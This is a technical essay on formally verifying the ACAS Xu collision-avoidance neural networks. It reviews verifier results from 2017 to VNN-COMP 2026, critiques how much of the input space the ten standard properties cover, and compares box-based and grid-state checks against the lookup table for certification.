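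- Output: weak left or COC has the lowest score
- Network: the one with weak left as the previous advisory and τ = 100 s

Katz and colleagues checked the ten properties with 171 queries, each testing one property on one network. They proved the property in 130 queries, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on five. The 166 finished queries took about ten days of computing. On average, property 4 took five minutes per network and property 1 took 2.7 hours.

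Of the 36 refutations, only the one for property 8 exposed a fault, the disagreement with the prototype table described earlier. The 35 for property 2 showed acceptable behaviour that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn COC can have the worst score even when the intruder is far away. A later section covers how well the other nine properties describe what the system must do.

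Katz and colleagues also tested one network for local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given input if its advisory stays the same when every input value changes by at most δ. Proof time rose steeply with δ. At one of the five points they chose, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. At another point, they proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found an input within δ = 0.05 that changed the advisory.

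### From hours to seconds

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, runs verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The ACAS Xu benchmark applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The organisers allow 116 seconds per instance so that all of them fit into six hours.

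The tools α,β-CROWN, PyRAT (from France) and Vibecheck each solved all 186, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. α,β-CROWN also won the competition overall in 2025 and 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. CORA solved 184 and NeuralSAT solved 183.

The best tools now mostly combine linear bound propagation with splitting and run on graphics processors. They first compute bounds for the whole region, as in the third method above, and α,β-CROWN adjusts the bounding lines by gradient ascent to make these bounds as tight as possible. If the bounds don't settle the property, the tool splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and never splits. It refuted 38 of the 47 false properties but proved only 54 of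 the 139 true ones, which gives an idea of how much splitting contributes.

Ladner and colleagues list a running time for each instance but identify the instances only by number. The numbers appear to follow the order of the properties and networks, since properties 3 and 4 then fail on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Read in this order, the list shows a definite result for all five of the 2017 timeouts. PyRAT proved property 1 for all 45 networks in 1 to 3 seconds each, where Reluplex had needed hours. Some of that speedup probably comes from better hardware. The time for property 6 fell from 50 hours to about 10 seconds.

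α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7 in 0.4 seconds, so the property is false. The network can advise a strong turn even when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds.

The old and new results conflict on property 2. Katz and colleagues tested 36 networks and reported 35 refutations and 1 proof, but the 2026 list has 34 refutations and 2 proofs for the same networks. Either Reluplex accepted a false counterexample on one network, perhaps because of rounding, or the two versions of the benchmark encode the property slightly differently.

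### Larger networks, and why five inputs help

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each and are among the smaller ones in the competition. But the 2026 results for α,β-CROWN show that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the property requires | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | a condition on the advisory or its score throughout a region | 186 of 186 |
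| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | the output stays above or below a given number | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | a generated image shows an obstacle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | same | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | same | 177 of 200 |
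| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | same | 18 of 18 |

These rates are only roughly comparable. The vision-transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude the instances that a basic method could already prove. But some VGGNet-16 instances let only one pixel change, so the effective number of inputs is much smaller than 150,528.

Verification tools do well on networks with few inputs, even networks with tens of millions of parameters. Halving the range of each of five inputs creates 32 pieces, and cutting each range into ten creates 100,000, which a graphics processor can work through in large batches. Halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. A verifier cuts a piece further only if the bounds there fail to settle the property, so it doesn't need a uniform grid.

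On smaller pieces, the bounds are tighter, as in the tent example, and more units are either active throughout or inactive throughout. The number of inputs also limits how many combinations of active and inactive units can occur. Each of the 50 units in an ACAS Xu network's first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space. With five inputs, these 50 boundaries divide the space into at most 2,369,936 regions, each with its own combination. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ combinations (about 10¹⁵) could occur. Later layers divide the regions further, so the total for the whole network is larger.

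For larger ReLU networks, PyRAT splits the units instead of the inputs. The amount of computation then depends on how many units the bounds leave undecided. The ReluSplitter benchmark makes the same properties harder to prove by rewriting networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function with more undecided units.

The number of inputs also affects which properties people can specify. An engineer can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with limits on five physical quantities, and property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed in its network's range. Nobody has comparable limits on pixel values that would pick out all photographs of a dog. Properties for image networks therefore usually start from one photograph and require that small changes leave the label unchanged. A proof of such a property applies only to images close to that photograph, and if the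 original label was wrong, it shows that the network gives all of them the same wrong label. For ACAS Xu, verifiers can also compare the network with the table region by region, as a later section explains.

### What does a proof depend on?

A counterexample is easy to check, but when a verifier reports that none exists, the user has to trust the program. The Reluplex algorithm is guaranteed to give correct answers in exact arithmetic, but its implementation uses rounded floating-point numbers because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of one kind and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They say this increases confidence in the answer but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

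Rounding also affects the network itself. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that a network could produce different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so an input that violated a property on one machine might satisfy it on another. They scored the tools twice. When only exact violations counted, three tools had 62 wrong or unsupported results between them. When violations within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ also counted, five tools had 495, because each newly accepted counterexample contradicted any tool that had reported a proof. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples, and a violation that depends on the tolerance no longer counts against another tool's proof.

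Ordinary programming errors are another risk. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one wrong result or invalid counterexample in the main track. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. On the ACAS Xu instances, the five best tools made no detected errors.

The competition can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample or the benchmark's designers know the answer. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. Those proofs may be correct, but the competition could not confirm this. The designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong results on other benchmarks, three of them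 on ACAS Xu.

The verifier can output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the tent function, the proof would list the two cases for b and the constraints that settle each one. In the active case these are y = 2 − x and x ≥ 1, which give y ≤ 1. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover all of X and that the arithmetic is right, and it can use exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits, so a bug in the search can't make the checker accept a false proof. Proofs for real networks can have the same form but are far longer. For property 1, Reluplex made an average of about 37,000 splits per network.

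Katz and colleagues named checkable proofs as a goal in 2017. Ladner and colleagues cite work on producing them from 2022 onwards, but the competition doesn't yet require them. Requiring them is a longer-term aim. For now, the main support for the 139 proved ACAS Xu instances is that three separately developed tools agree on all of them. The tools use overlapping methods, so they could in principle share a mistake, but their agreement is much better evidence than one run of one program.

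Even a checked proof usually describes an idealised network that computes with real numbers, whereas an aircraft would run a rounded version on particular hardware. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Property 3 requires only that some other advisory score lower than COC, by any amount, so a rounding error could reverse a very close result. A proof that the gap is larger than any possible rounding error would also cover the network on the aircraft.

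## Do the ten standard properties say what the system must do?

None of the ten standard properties, which Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017, refers to a lookup table. MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, uses them in a worked example called *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*. The company says the example will show that the networks "correctly and reliably reproduce the predictions of the lookup tables". One step, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, checks the ten properties. The networks fail 47 of the 186 checks in that step, although people often say that they "were verified".

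So the claim can only mean that most of these properties hold on most of the networks. How much that matters depends on how many situations the properties cover and whether they specify the right behaviour.

### How much of the input space do they cover?

Property 7 applies to the whole input range of its network: distances up to 60,760 ft, all angles, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. The share of the input space that any other property covers is the product of the shares it covers of the five input ranges. Property 1, for example, covers 7.9% of the distance range, 5% of each speed range and all angles, so it covers 0.079 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.02%, of the input space.

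| Property | Share of one network's input space | Networks in the original scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 45 |
| 2 | 0.02% (same region) | 36 |
| 3 | 1 part in 40 million | 42 |
| 4 | zero, because ψ must be exactly 0 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 part in 176 million | 1 |
| 6 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 7 | 100% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.11% | 1 |
| 9 | 1 part in 32 million | 1 |
| 10 | 0.003% | 1 |

Across all 45 networks, the properties cover about 2.2% of the input space. Nearly all of that comes from property 7, which does not hold. The other nine cover about 0.02%, mostly through properties 1 and 2, which limit the score of clear of conflict (COC) without restricting which advisory the network chooses. The properties that limit the advisory and hold (3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) cover about one part in 85,000 of the input space, and the required advisory in almost all of that region is COC. Those that require a turn cover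 one part in 41 million of the input space.

Volume is a crude measure, since real encounters aren't spread evenly over the input space and a small region can matter a great deal. But the regions that call for a turn are strange places to test a collision-avoidance system:

- In property 3, the aircraft close at 1,940 ft/s or more from at most 1,800 ft, so they meet within about 0.93 seconds. A strong turn moves the ownship roughly 22 ft sideways in that time. If the aircraft have no vertical separation, they will pass within 500 ft of each other, a near mid-air collision (NMAC), whatever the network advises.
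- In property 5, the intruder is 250 to 400 ft away with no vertical separation, which already counts as an NMAC.
- In property 4, a turn could help, because the aircraft have three to nine seconds left. But the property applies only if their headings are exactly parallel. After one second of a weak turn the headings differ by 1.5 degrees, and the property no longer requires anything.
- Property 9 describes two slow aircraft at least 2,000 ft apart, with time to manoeuvre. It covers one network out of 45.

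### A useless controller that passes

Suppose a controller advises a weak left in the regions of properties 3 and 4, a strong right in the region of property 5 and a strong left in the region of property 9, in each case only on the networks the property covers. Everywhere else, it gives COC the lowest (best) score and so advises COC. This controller would satisfy all ten properties and pass all 186 checks in the competition version. A ReLU network could implement it, because the regions don't touch and the scores can change continuously between them.

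If two aircraft 20,000 ft apart fly straight at each other at 600 and 400 ft/s, both are too slow for property 3 to apply, so the controller advises COC until they collide. Property 3 does little for faster aircraft either. They cross its 300 ft band in about 0.15 seconds, and the system issues one advisory per second, so it would usually issue none while they are in the band.

The public networks fail 47 of the 186 checks, so the useless controller scores better than they do on this benchmark. That doesn't make the public networks bad. The evidence that networks of this kind avoid collisions comes from simulations by Julian and colleagues, and the ten properties add very little to it.

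*Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR verification platform, lists properties an engineer might want: no COC when an intruder is nearby, no advisory that may lead to a collision, and no strong turn when a weak one would be enough. It then demonstrates the platform on properties 1 and 3, which are far narrower.

### What were the properties for?

Damour and colleagues argue in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that the ten properties have no explicit link to the avoidance standard and are not enough for certification. The properties lack the traceability that requirements-based verification calls for. Property 5 cannot be traced to a requirement in the standard, and most of the standard's requirements have no corresponding property.

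One defence of the properties is that the 2017 paper set out to demonstrate a solver, Reluplex. The paper's stated contribution is that Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could. The standard did not exist until 2020, so the properties could not have been traced to it. Katz and colleagues picked properties of three kinds: no unnecessary turns, no inconsistent alerts within a region, and no strong turns when vertical separation is large. Each is a sensible sanity check, and property 8 did expose a real fault. The competition also exists to demonstrate solvers. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that it extended properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks because Katz and colleagues had done so in later work.

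I find this defence convincing for the paper's method but less so for the way people describe its results, including in the paper itself.

Its introduction reports a proof that the network always advises COC if the intruder is sufficiently far away. This refers to property 6, which covers one network and only some intruders. They must be flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the ownship and be at least 40 degrees off its nose, which excludes every head-on encounter. MathWorks also omits these limits and describes property 6 as requiring COC whenever the aircraft are more than 12,000 ft apart. A system that obeyed this version would be dangerous, because two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each are five seconds from meeting at that distance.

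### Do the standard tables satisfy the properties?

In 2026 Boniol and colleagues checked the properties on the five tables of the published standard, using decision diagrams that reproduce the advisory for every grid state. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each failed on at least one table. They conclude that the tables violate several properties previously shown to hold on the networks.

That conclusion is too broad. Katz and colleagues stated each of properties 5 to 10 for a single network, with a particular previous advisory and τ (time until loss of vertical separation). Boniol and colleagues extended all of these except property 8 to all five tables. The results look different when the two scopes are separated. The table below includes property 8 because the networks and the standard tables differ on it.

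| Property | Original scope | Public networks, in scope | Standard tables, in scope | Standard tables, outside scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any previous advisory | holds on all 45 | reported to fail after COC, strong left and strong right | none |
| 2 | any previous advisory except COC | fails on 34 of 36 | reported to fail after strong left and strong right | reported to fail after COC |
| 5 | COC, τ = 0 s | holds | holds | fails after weak right and strong right |
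| 7 | COC, τ = 100 s | fails | holds | fails after weak left and weak right |
| 8 | weak left, τ = 100 s | fails | holds | not applicable |

On the standard tables, properties 5 and 7 fail only after the extension. Nobody had claimed that a system should advise a strong right in the region of property 5 when it has already advised a weak right, so this failure doesn't contradict any earlier result. Within their original scope, properties 7 and 8 hold on the standard tables but fail on the networks. If the prototype table agreed with the standard tables there, these failures are errors in the networks, not in the properties.

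Katz and colleagues refuted Property 2 on nearly all the networks they tested, and MathWorks also found violations on five of the nine networks left out of those tests. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counted at least 23,547 violations on a single network after rounding the inputs to three decimal places, which suggests that the violations are not isolated inputs.

That leaves property 1 as the only one that might hold on the networks and fail on the standard tables in its original scope. Property 1 limits the score of COC to 1,500, and under property 2 COC must not have the worst score, but the diagrams store only the best advisory. Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they expressed either property without scores. They report that every counterexample is a genuine violation in the original tables, which contain the costs, but they do not give the condition they checked or an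 example.

The two properties share the same input region and have the same result on all five tables, as would happen if both had become "the advisory is COC". A failure would then mean that a table advises a turn somewhere in the region. That would not by itself violate either original property, because COC could still be a close second with a low cost. Even a direct check of the costs would need care, because the limit of 1,500 was chosen for the networks' scores. In the standard tables, Damour and colleagues found an offset of 4,000 in the cost of COC in some states where the previous advisory was a turn.

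Such translations are easy to get wrong. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes property 2 as requiring that COC not be the *best* advisory. The property covers only intruders that are much slower than the ownship and at least 44 seconds away, where COC is usually the sensible advisory, so this version counts sensible advisories as violations.

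The passes are also hard to interpret. The diagrams cover only grid states, and a property holds trivially if its region contains none. If the 39 values of θ and of ψ are evenly spaced, they are about 0.165 radians apart, so the region of property 3 contains at most one value of each. It contains no states unless the grid includes a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 ft. Boniol and colleagues do not report how many states they checked for each property.

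### When a table and a written property disagree, which is the requirement?

Boniol and colleagues end by asking whether the ground truth lies in the tables or in higher-level statements of what the system should do. Katz and colleagues had faced the same choice in 2017. They gave up property 2 when the networks violated it, because the networks were intended to repeat the previous advisory. When a network violated property 8, they attributed the violation to an error in the network, because its output differed from the table. Both decisions are consistent with treating the table as the requirement and the written property as a guess about its contents.

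There are good reasons to do so. The table gives an answer for every grid state, its designers tested it in simulations, and the standard gives the working algorithm precedence over the written description. Someone who writes a property as a sentence can easily miss a case, as happened with property 2.

But the table is also only a means to an end. An optimiser produced it from a simplified model, and designers have overruled such tables when they disliked the results. The prototype table, for example, was replaced because it caused too many split alerts. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes a clearer case in a simplified vertical system. Its optimised policy tended to advise COC when an NMAC was imminent and unavoidable, because the collision penalty was the same whatever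 the system did and an alert added a further penalty. That advice would make little sense to a pilot, so Julian and colleagues used the advisory for τ = 6 seconds whenever less time remained (in the vertical system, τ is the time until *horizontal* separation is lost).

The same paper notes that more work is needed to develop properties that ensure safe operation, and it derives one from the physics of the encounter. An advisory is "safeable" if the ownship can follow it for one second and still avoid an NMAC by then switching to the strongest available climb or descent. The system must never give an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. This property applies wherever the choice of advisory can decide the outcome, so the useless controller above would fail the horizontal version of it.

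Checking this property on nine networks took 42,032 Reluplex queries and 11 hours. About 9% of the queries (3,957) produced a counterexample, most often for COC. Some counterexamples may be harmless, because the method enlarges the unsafe regions to give them straight edges and assumes the worst case for the horizontal closing speed. Finding out whether the network copied the table badly or the table has the same fault requires looking up the neighbouring states in the table.

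The answer therefore differs for developers and for the people who maintain the standard. For a developer implementing the standard, the table is the requirement, so a property that the table violates cannot also be a requirement for the network. If property 1 does fail on the standard tables, any network that satisfies it must depart from the standard in at least one state. For the maintainers, the same counterexample is a reason to examine the table. They can simulate the encounter and then either correct the property or change the table. If they change the table, every network trained on the old one needs retraining.

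## How can the table itself serve as the specification?

If the table is the specification, a developer can check a network against every entry instead of against ten written properties. Checking is difficult between the grid states, where the table has no entries but a network can still change its advisory.

To deal with this, Damour and colleagues proposed in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* to check the network region by region and keep the original table entries for the regions where it fails. Their work came out of a group of AI researchers and certification specialists from aviation, rail and other industries. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, explains that the group chose ACAS Xu as the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)", meaning that the network only has to stand in for a known function whose correct answers are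 available.

### The rule for one box

The method cuts the input space into boxes at the table's grid values. When the inputs are distance and two angles, each box has three dimensions and a grid state at each of its eight corners. If the two speeds also vary, each box has five dimensions and 32 corners. Every input within the table's range lies in some box.

For each box, let LUT(box) be the set of advisories that the lookup table gives for points in the box, and NN(box) the set of advisories that the neural network can return there. The network agrees with the table on that box if

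NN(box) ⊆ LUT(box)

so that every advisory the network can return is one that the table also gives. With nearest-neighbour lookup, each point in a box rounds to one of its corners, so LUT(box) is just the set of advisories at the corners.

The safety net stores the boxes that fail, together with their table entries. In flight, a small program checks whether the current state lies in one of these boxes. If it does, the system takes the advisory from the stored entries. Otherwise, it runs the network.

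### Two boxes worked by hand

In the HCAS grid, 11,000 and 13,000 ft are neighbouring distances, and the angles are 9 degrees apart. This example uses two boxes of that size, with invented scores for each advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

In the first box, all eight corners give clear of conflict (COC), so the network must return COC throughout. Suppose linear bounds, the fast method described earlier, show that everywhere in the box the network's cost is at most 40 for COC and at least 95 for every other advisory. That proves the network agrees with the table in this box, and the verifier can move on.

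The second box lies on a decision boundary. Its four corners at 11,000 ft give a strong left and its four corners at 13,000 ft give COC, so the network may return only these two advisories. For simplicity, suppose the network's costs depend only on distance and right turns have very high costs.

| Distance | Strong left | Weak left | COC | Network's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 ft | 40 | 51 | 64 | strong left |
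| 12,000 ft | 50 | 51 | 54 | strong left |
| 12,200 ft | 52 | 51 | 52 | weak left |
| 13,000 ft | 60 | 51 | 44 | COC |

The network agrees with the table at every corner, but between 12,100 and 12,300 ft it returns a weak left, so the box fails. A pilot might consider a weak left a reasonable compromise between a strong turn and no turn, but the rule doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is.

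If the weak left had a cost of 53 instead of 51, the box would pass, because the lower of the two permitted advisories' costs never exceeds 52. This is harder to prove than agreement in the first box. Neither permitted advisory has a lower cost than the weak left throughout the box, so the verifier has to show that at least one of them does at every point, which usually means splitting the box.

The rule is also lenient in some ways. The table, with rounding, switches from COC to a strong left at 12,000 ft, but a network that waits until 11,000 ft would pass too. If the aircraft are closing at 1,000 ft/s, that delays the turn by a second.

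A network can even omit a thin region and still pass. Suppose the table gives COC, strong left and COC at three successive distances, whatever the angles. The boxes between these distances all permit COC, so a network that returns only COC there passes, although it is wrong at the grid states at the middle distance. This can't happen along a simple boundary between two wide regions, because the grid states on the boundary also belong to boxes that permit only one advisory.

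The system built by Damour and colleagues is guaranteed to match the table exactly only in boxes with a single advisory, which make up 87% of the boxes in their experiment. In the other 13%, the network is guaranteed only to return one of the advisories at the corners. This is weaker than their statement that the system's outputs are guaranteed to be exactly the same as the table's.

Another option is to leave out the boundaries between advisories. Irfan, Julian and colleagues did this in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* for a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They merged neighbouring grid states that have the same advisory into larger blocks and checked whether the network returned that advisory throughout each block. They argue that a network has to change its advisory somewhere near a boundary, so it makes no sense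 to forbid any change there. But their blocks also leave out some areas that aren't boundaries, and they checked only about 1% of the blocks, as a proof of concept. The subset rule covers the whole space but sets a looser requirement in the mixed boxes.

### The 2021 experiment

Damour and colleagues tested their method on part of the input space. They set τ to 0 s, the ownship's speed to 438 ft/s and the intruder's to 414 ft/s, which left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. They justify these speeds as usually the worst case, since the advisories are similar at lower speeds. That argument doesn't cover higher speeds, and the standard allows up to about 1,013 ft/s.

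They compared three network designs: the one from the Reluplex paper, a version with layers of 50 units that they trained themselves, and one whose layers shrink from 128 units to 16. They first ran DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds. It took 14 to 16 minutes for each design, or about 3 milliseconds per box. DeepPoly can prove agreement but can't refute it, so they passed the undecided boxes to two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, which took another 48 to 63 hours.

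The boxes that were slow to verify were mostly those where ACAS Xu advises a turn. The costs of different advisories are close together there, so loose bounds aren't enough to determine which is lowest.

Christensen and colleagues report agreement rates of 95.4% and 95.8% for the two newly trained designs. They calculated these rates by comparing individual grid states, not boxes.

The size of the safety net is less certain because published figures differ for two of the three designs. Damour and colleagues report 974 kB for the Reluplex design and 4.1 kB and 4.0 kB for the two newer ones. Christensen and colleagues give 162 kB and 39 kB for the newer designs. Damour and colleagues store two opposite corners of each failed box, which takes six four-byte numbers, or 24 bytes. Their sizes therefore correspond to about 40,600 failed boxes for the Reluplex design and about 170 for each of the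 others.

Later results make the smallest figures look doubtful. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from the Toulouse research institute where the work continued, reports tests on the same number of boxes. Even the best network failed on about 18,000 of them, and storing those would need 431 kB. The 24 bytes per box cover only the coordinates, so the table entries would need more space. These sizes can't be compared with the 4 GB of the full system, because they apply to one pair of speeds and one value of τ.

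### What would the full range of speeds require?

Damour and colleagues count 36.784 million five-dimensional boxes. They write the number as "36,784.10^6", using a French decimal comma, which an English reader would take for 36.8 billion. The table's dimensions confirm the smaller number. The standard tables have 12 values for each speed and therefore 11 intervals, so letting both speeds vary multiplies the 304,000 fixed-speed boxes by 11 × 11 = 121, giving 36,784,000. ANITI also reports 34,352,549 proved boxes as 93.4% of the total, which implies about 36.78 million.

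If the time grew in proportion, DeepPoly would need 28 to 32 hours and the exact solvers would need 242 to 318 days. Each box is a separate problem, so 100 similar computers could finish the exact solvers' work in about three days.

ANITI gives figures for the full range of speeds that show how much the time depends on the network:

| Network | Proved, fixed speeds | Time | Proved, all speeds | Time |
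|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Reluplex paper | 84% | 5 days | | over a year |
| Adversarially trained | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Built with DEEL-LIP | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

Adversarial training adds inputs chosen to provoke mistakes. DEEL-LIP is a software library for networks whose output can't change faster than a set rate. That limit probably helps the verifier by keeping the bounds tight. The network from the Reluplex paper was the slowest to check and the least faithful. Part of its failure rate may come from the difference between the prototype table and the standard.

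Multiplying by 121 gives only a rough estimate. The result is 86 days for the adversarially trained network, which took 29, and about two days for the DEEL-LIP network, which took three.

The safety net also grows. The adversarially trained network left about 2.43 million boxes unproved. A five-dimensional box needs ten numbers, or 40 bytes, so the coordinates alone would take up 97 MB, far more than the networks. Identifying each box by a four-byte number instead would reduce this to about 10 MB. Both estimates are for τ = 0 s only, and the standard tables have nine other values of τ.

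### Checking grid states instead of boxes

Checking the network is much faster if the system rounds its inputs before they reach it. Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed this for ACAS Xu in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. If f is the network and q rounds an input x to the nearest grid state, the system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). The network then receives only finitely many different inputs, so a developer can run it on all of them.

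They tested this on a version of HCAS with four values for each speed. For one previous advisory and one value of τ, the grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states. Running a network with five layers of 50 units on every state took 0.384 seconds on one processor core, and a network with seven layers of 100 units took 0.866 seconds. ReluVal, a conventional verifier, took 171 seconds to check property 9 alone on the larger network. At the smaller network's rate, running all 449 million states in the standard tables would take less than four minutes.

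Jia and Rinard used the method to check written properties, and in 2026 Christensen and colleagues used it to check agreement with the table. Christensen's team ran their networks on every grid state of HCAS and VCAS, the simplified horizontal and vertical systems, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In use, their system rounds the input, looks for it among the stored states, and runs the network only if there is no match.

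| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, each with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| States where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| States in the safety net | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

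The combined system matches the table at every grid state however bad the network is, because the safety net has an entry for each of the network's mistakes. More mistakes only make the system larger. If the network always returned COC, for example, the safety net would need an entry for every state that calls for an alert.

Most of the VCAS total is overhead from how the software stores entries. Each entry takes about 280 bytes, although its four coordinates and advisory need only 17. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. A later section compares such systems with a plain table of advisories.

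They also found that training small networks only to name the best advisory, rather than to learn all the scores, reduced the share of states in the safety net at least tenfold. This training suits HCAS and VCAS, which just pick the best advisory, but the full ACAS Xu needs all the scores. The networks in the 2021 experiment do output costs, but the box rule checks only which cost is lowest. Both methods therefore guarantee agreement for a single intruder in an exactly known state, before the system applies any online costs.

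### Which guarantee is stronger?

Neither guarantee includes the other.

| | Agreement in boxes | Agreement at grid states |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the network in flight | exact measurements | measurements rounded to the grid |
| What the developer checks | every point in each box | one point per grid state |
| Permitted advisories near a boundary | any advisory at a corner of the box | only the table's advisory |
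| Method | a verifier | running the network |
| Time | hours to months | seconds to minutes |

In the boundary box from the worked example, the network is correct at every corner, so it passes the grid check with nothing to store. With rounding, the faulty strip does no harm, because the system treats an intruder at 12,200 ft as being at 13,000 ft and returns COC. If the system didn't round, it would return a weak left there, and the grid check would have missed the error. The grid check is therefore reliable only if the rounding step is part of the system that flies.

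With that step, the guarantee extends beyond the grid, because every input within range rounds to a grid state and the system returns the table's advisory for that state, as a nearest-neighbour lookup would. Christensen and colleagues limit the guarantee to the grid and leave continuous regions to future work, partly because they describe the original systems as interpolating between table entries. However, Irfan and colleagues describe nearest-neighbour lookup for ACAS sXu, as Julian and colleagues do for the Xu prototype. If nearest-neighbour lookup is the reference, the guarantee covers inputs between grid states too.

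Rounding removes the smooth scores between grid states that sometimes helped networks in simulations. It can also be coarse. With angles 9 degrees apart, an intruder 20,000 ft away may be almost 1,600 ft to one side of where the system places it. The original table has the same weakness. Jia and Rinard point out that a developer could use a finer grid, as long as it includes all the table's states. The network would then fill in the values between the table's states, but the table would no longer give a correct answer for every input.

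Checking grid states also avoids the rounding errors that complicate conventional proofs. When a developer runs the aircraft's own program on every grid state, on the same hardware, the outputs are the same as those the aircraft will compute. Jia and Rinard therefore describe their results as exact. The method also works for any kind of network because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

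The grid check looks like the better choice if the network should be a faithful copy of the standard. It is quicker and simpler, and it requires the network to match the table's advisory at boundaries. Box proofs are worth the extra effort if the designers want the network to use exact measurements, but advisories may then change slightly earlier or later than in the table.

### Why train and test on the same data?

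Christensen and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the whole table, as Damour and colleagues had done. In most machine learning this would be a serious mistake, because a network can do well on examples it has memorised and still do badly on new ones.

The network's whole purpose is to memorise the table. When inputs are rounded to the table's grid, the network receives only grid states, and the developer has the correct answer for all of them. An agreement rate of 99.65% is therefore measured over every state the network can receive, rather than estimated from a sample.

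Holding back test data would make the system worse. Leaving out a fifth of the standard tables would remove about 90 million states from the training data. The network would probably make more mistakes on those states, and each mistake would take up space in the safety net. The held-out test would only estimate the number of mistakes, which the developer can count directly.

This reasoning depends on the rounding. A network can match the table at every grid state and still behave erratically between them, as in the boundary box. Perfect agreement with the table is therefore not enough if the network receives exact measurements in flight, because some will fall between grid states. Box proofs cover those inputs, so a developer who uses such proofs can still train on the entire table.

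Testing every state on the grid can't show that the sensors have identified the right state or that the table's advisory is a good one. Christensen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that testing every possible scenario ensures accurate outputs in real-world applications.

If the same table is used for training and testing, a file error that changes some entries before training can also go unnoticed, because the network learns the wrong advisories and still passes the test. Testing on a held-out portion of the same file wouldn't reliably expose the error either. The developer has to compare every number in the working copy with the published table before training.

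## How would such a system be argued to an aviation authority?

Agreement with the table helps a manufacturer only if an aviation authority accepts it as evidence. Damour and colleagues therefore wrote an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence, such as proofs and test results, to a claim about their system. It has 120 elements and follows ARP4754A, the industry guidance for developing aircraft systems. Existing standards such as DO-178C cover the ordinary software, including the safety net that takes over where the network may disagree with the table, but no standard covered the network itself when Damour and colleagues wrote.

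The main argument has four steps:

1. Authorities recognise the standardised table, so its decisions are the reference for correct behaviour.
2. The network agrees with the table in every box outside the safety net.
3. In the remaining boxes, the system uses the table's own entries.
4. The system therefore behaves like the table everywhere and meets its functional requirements.

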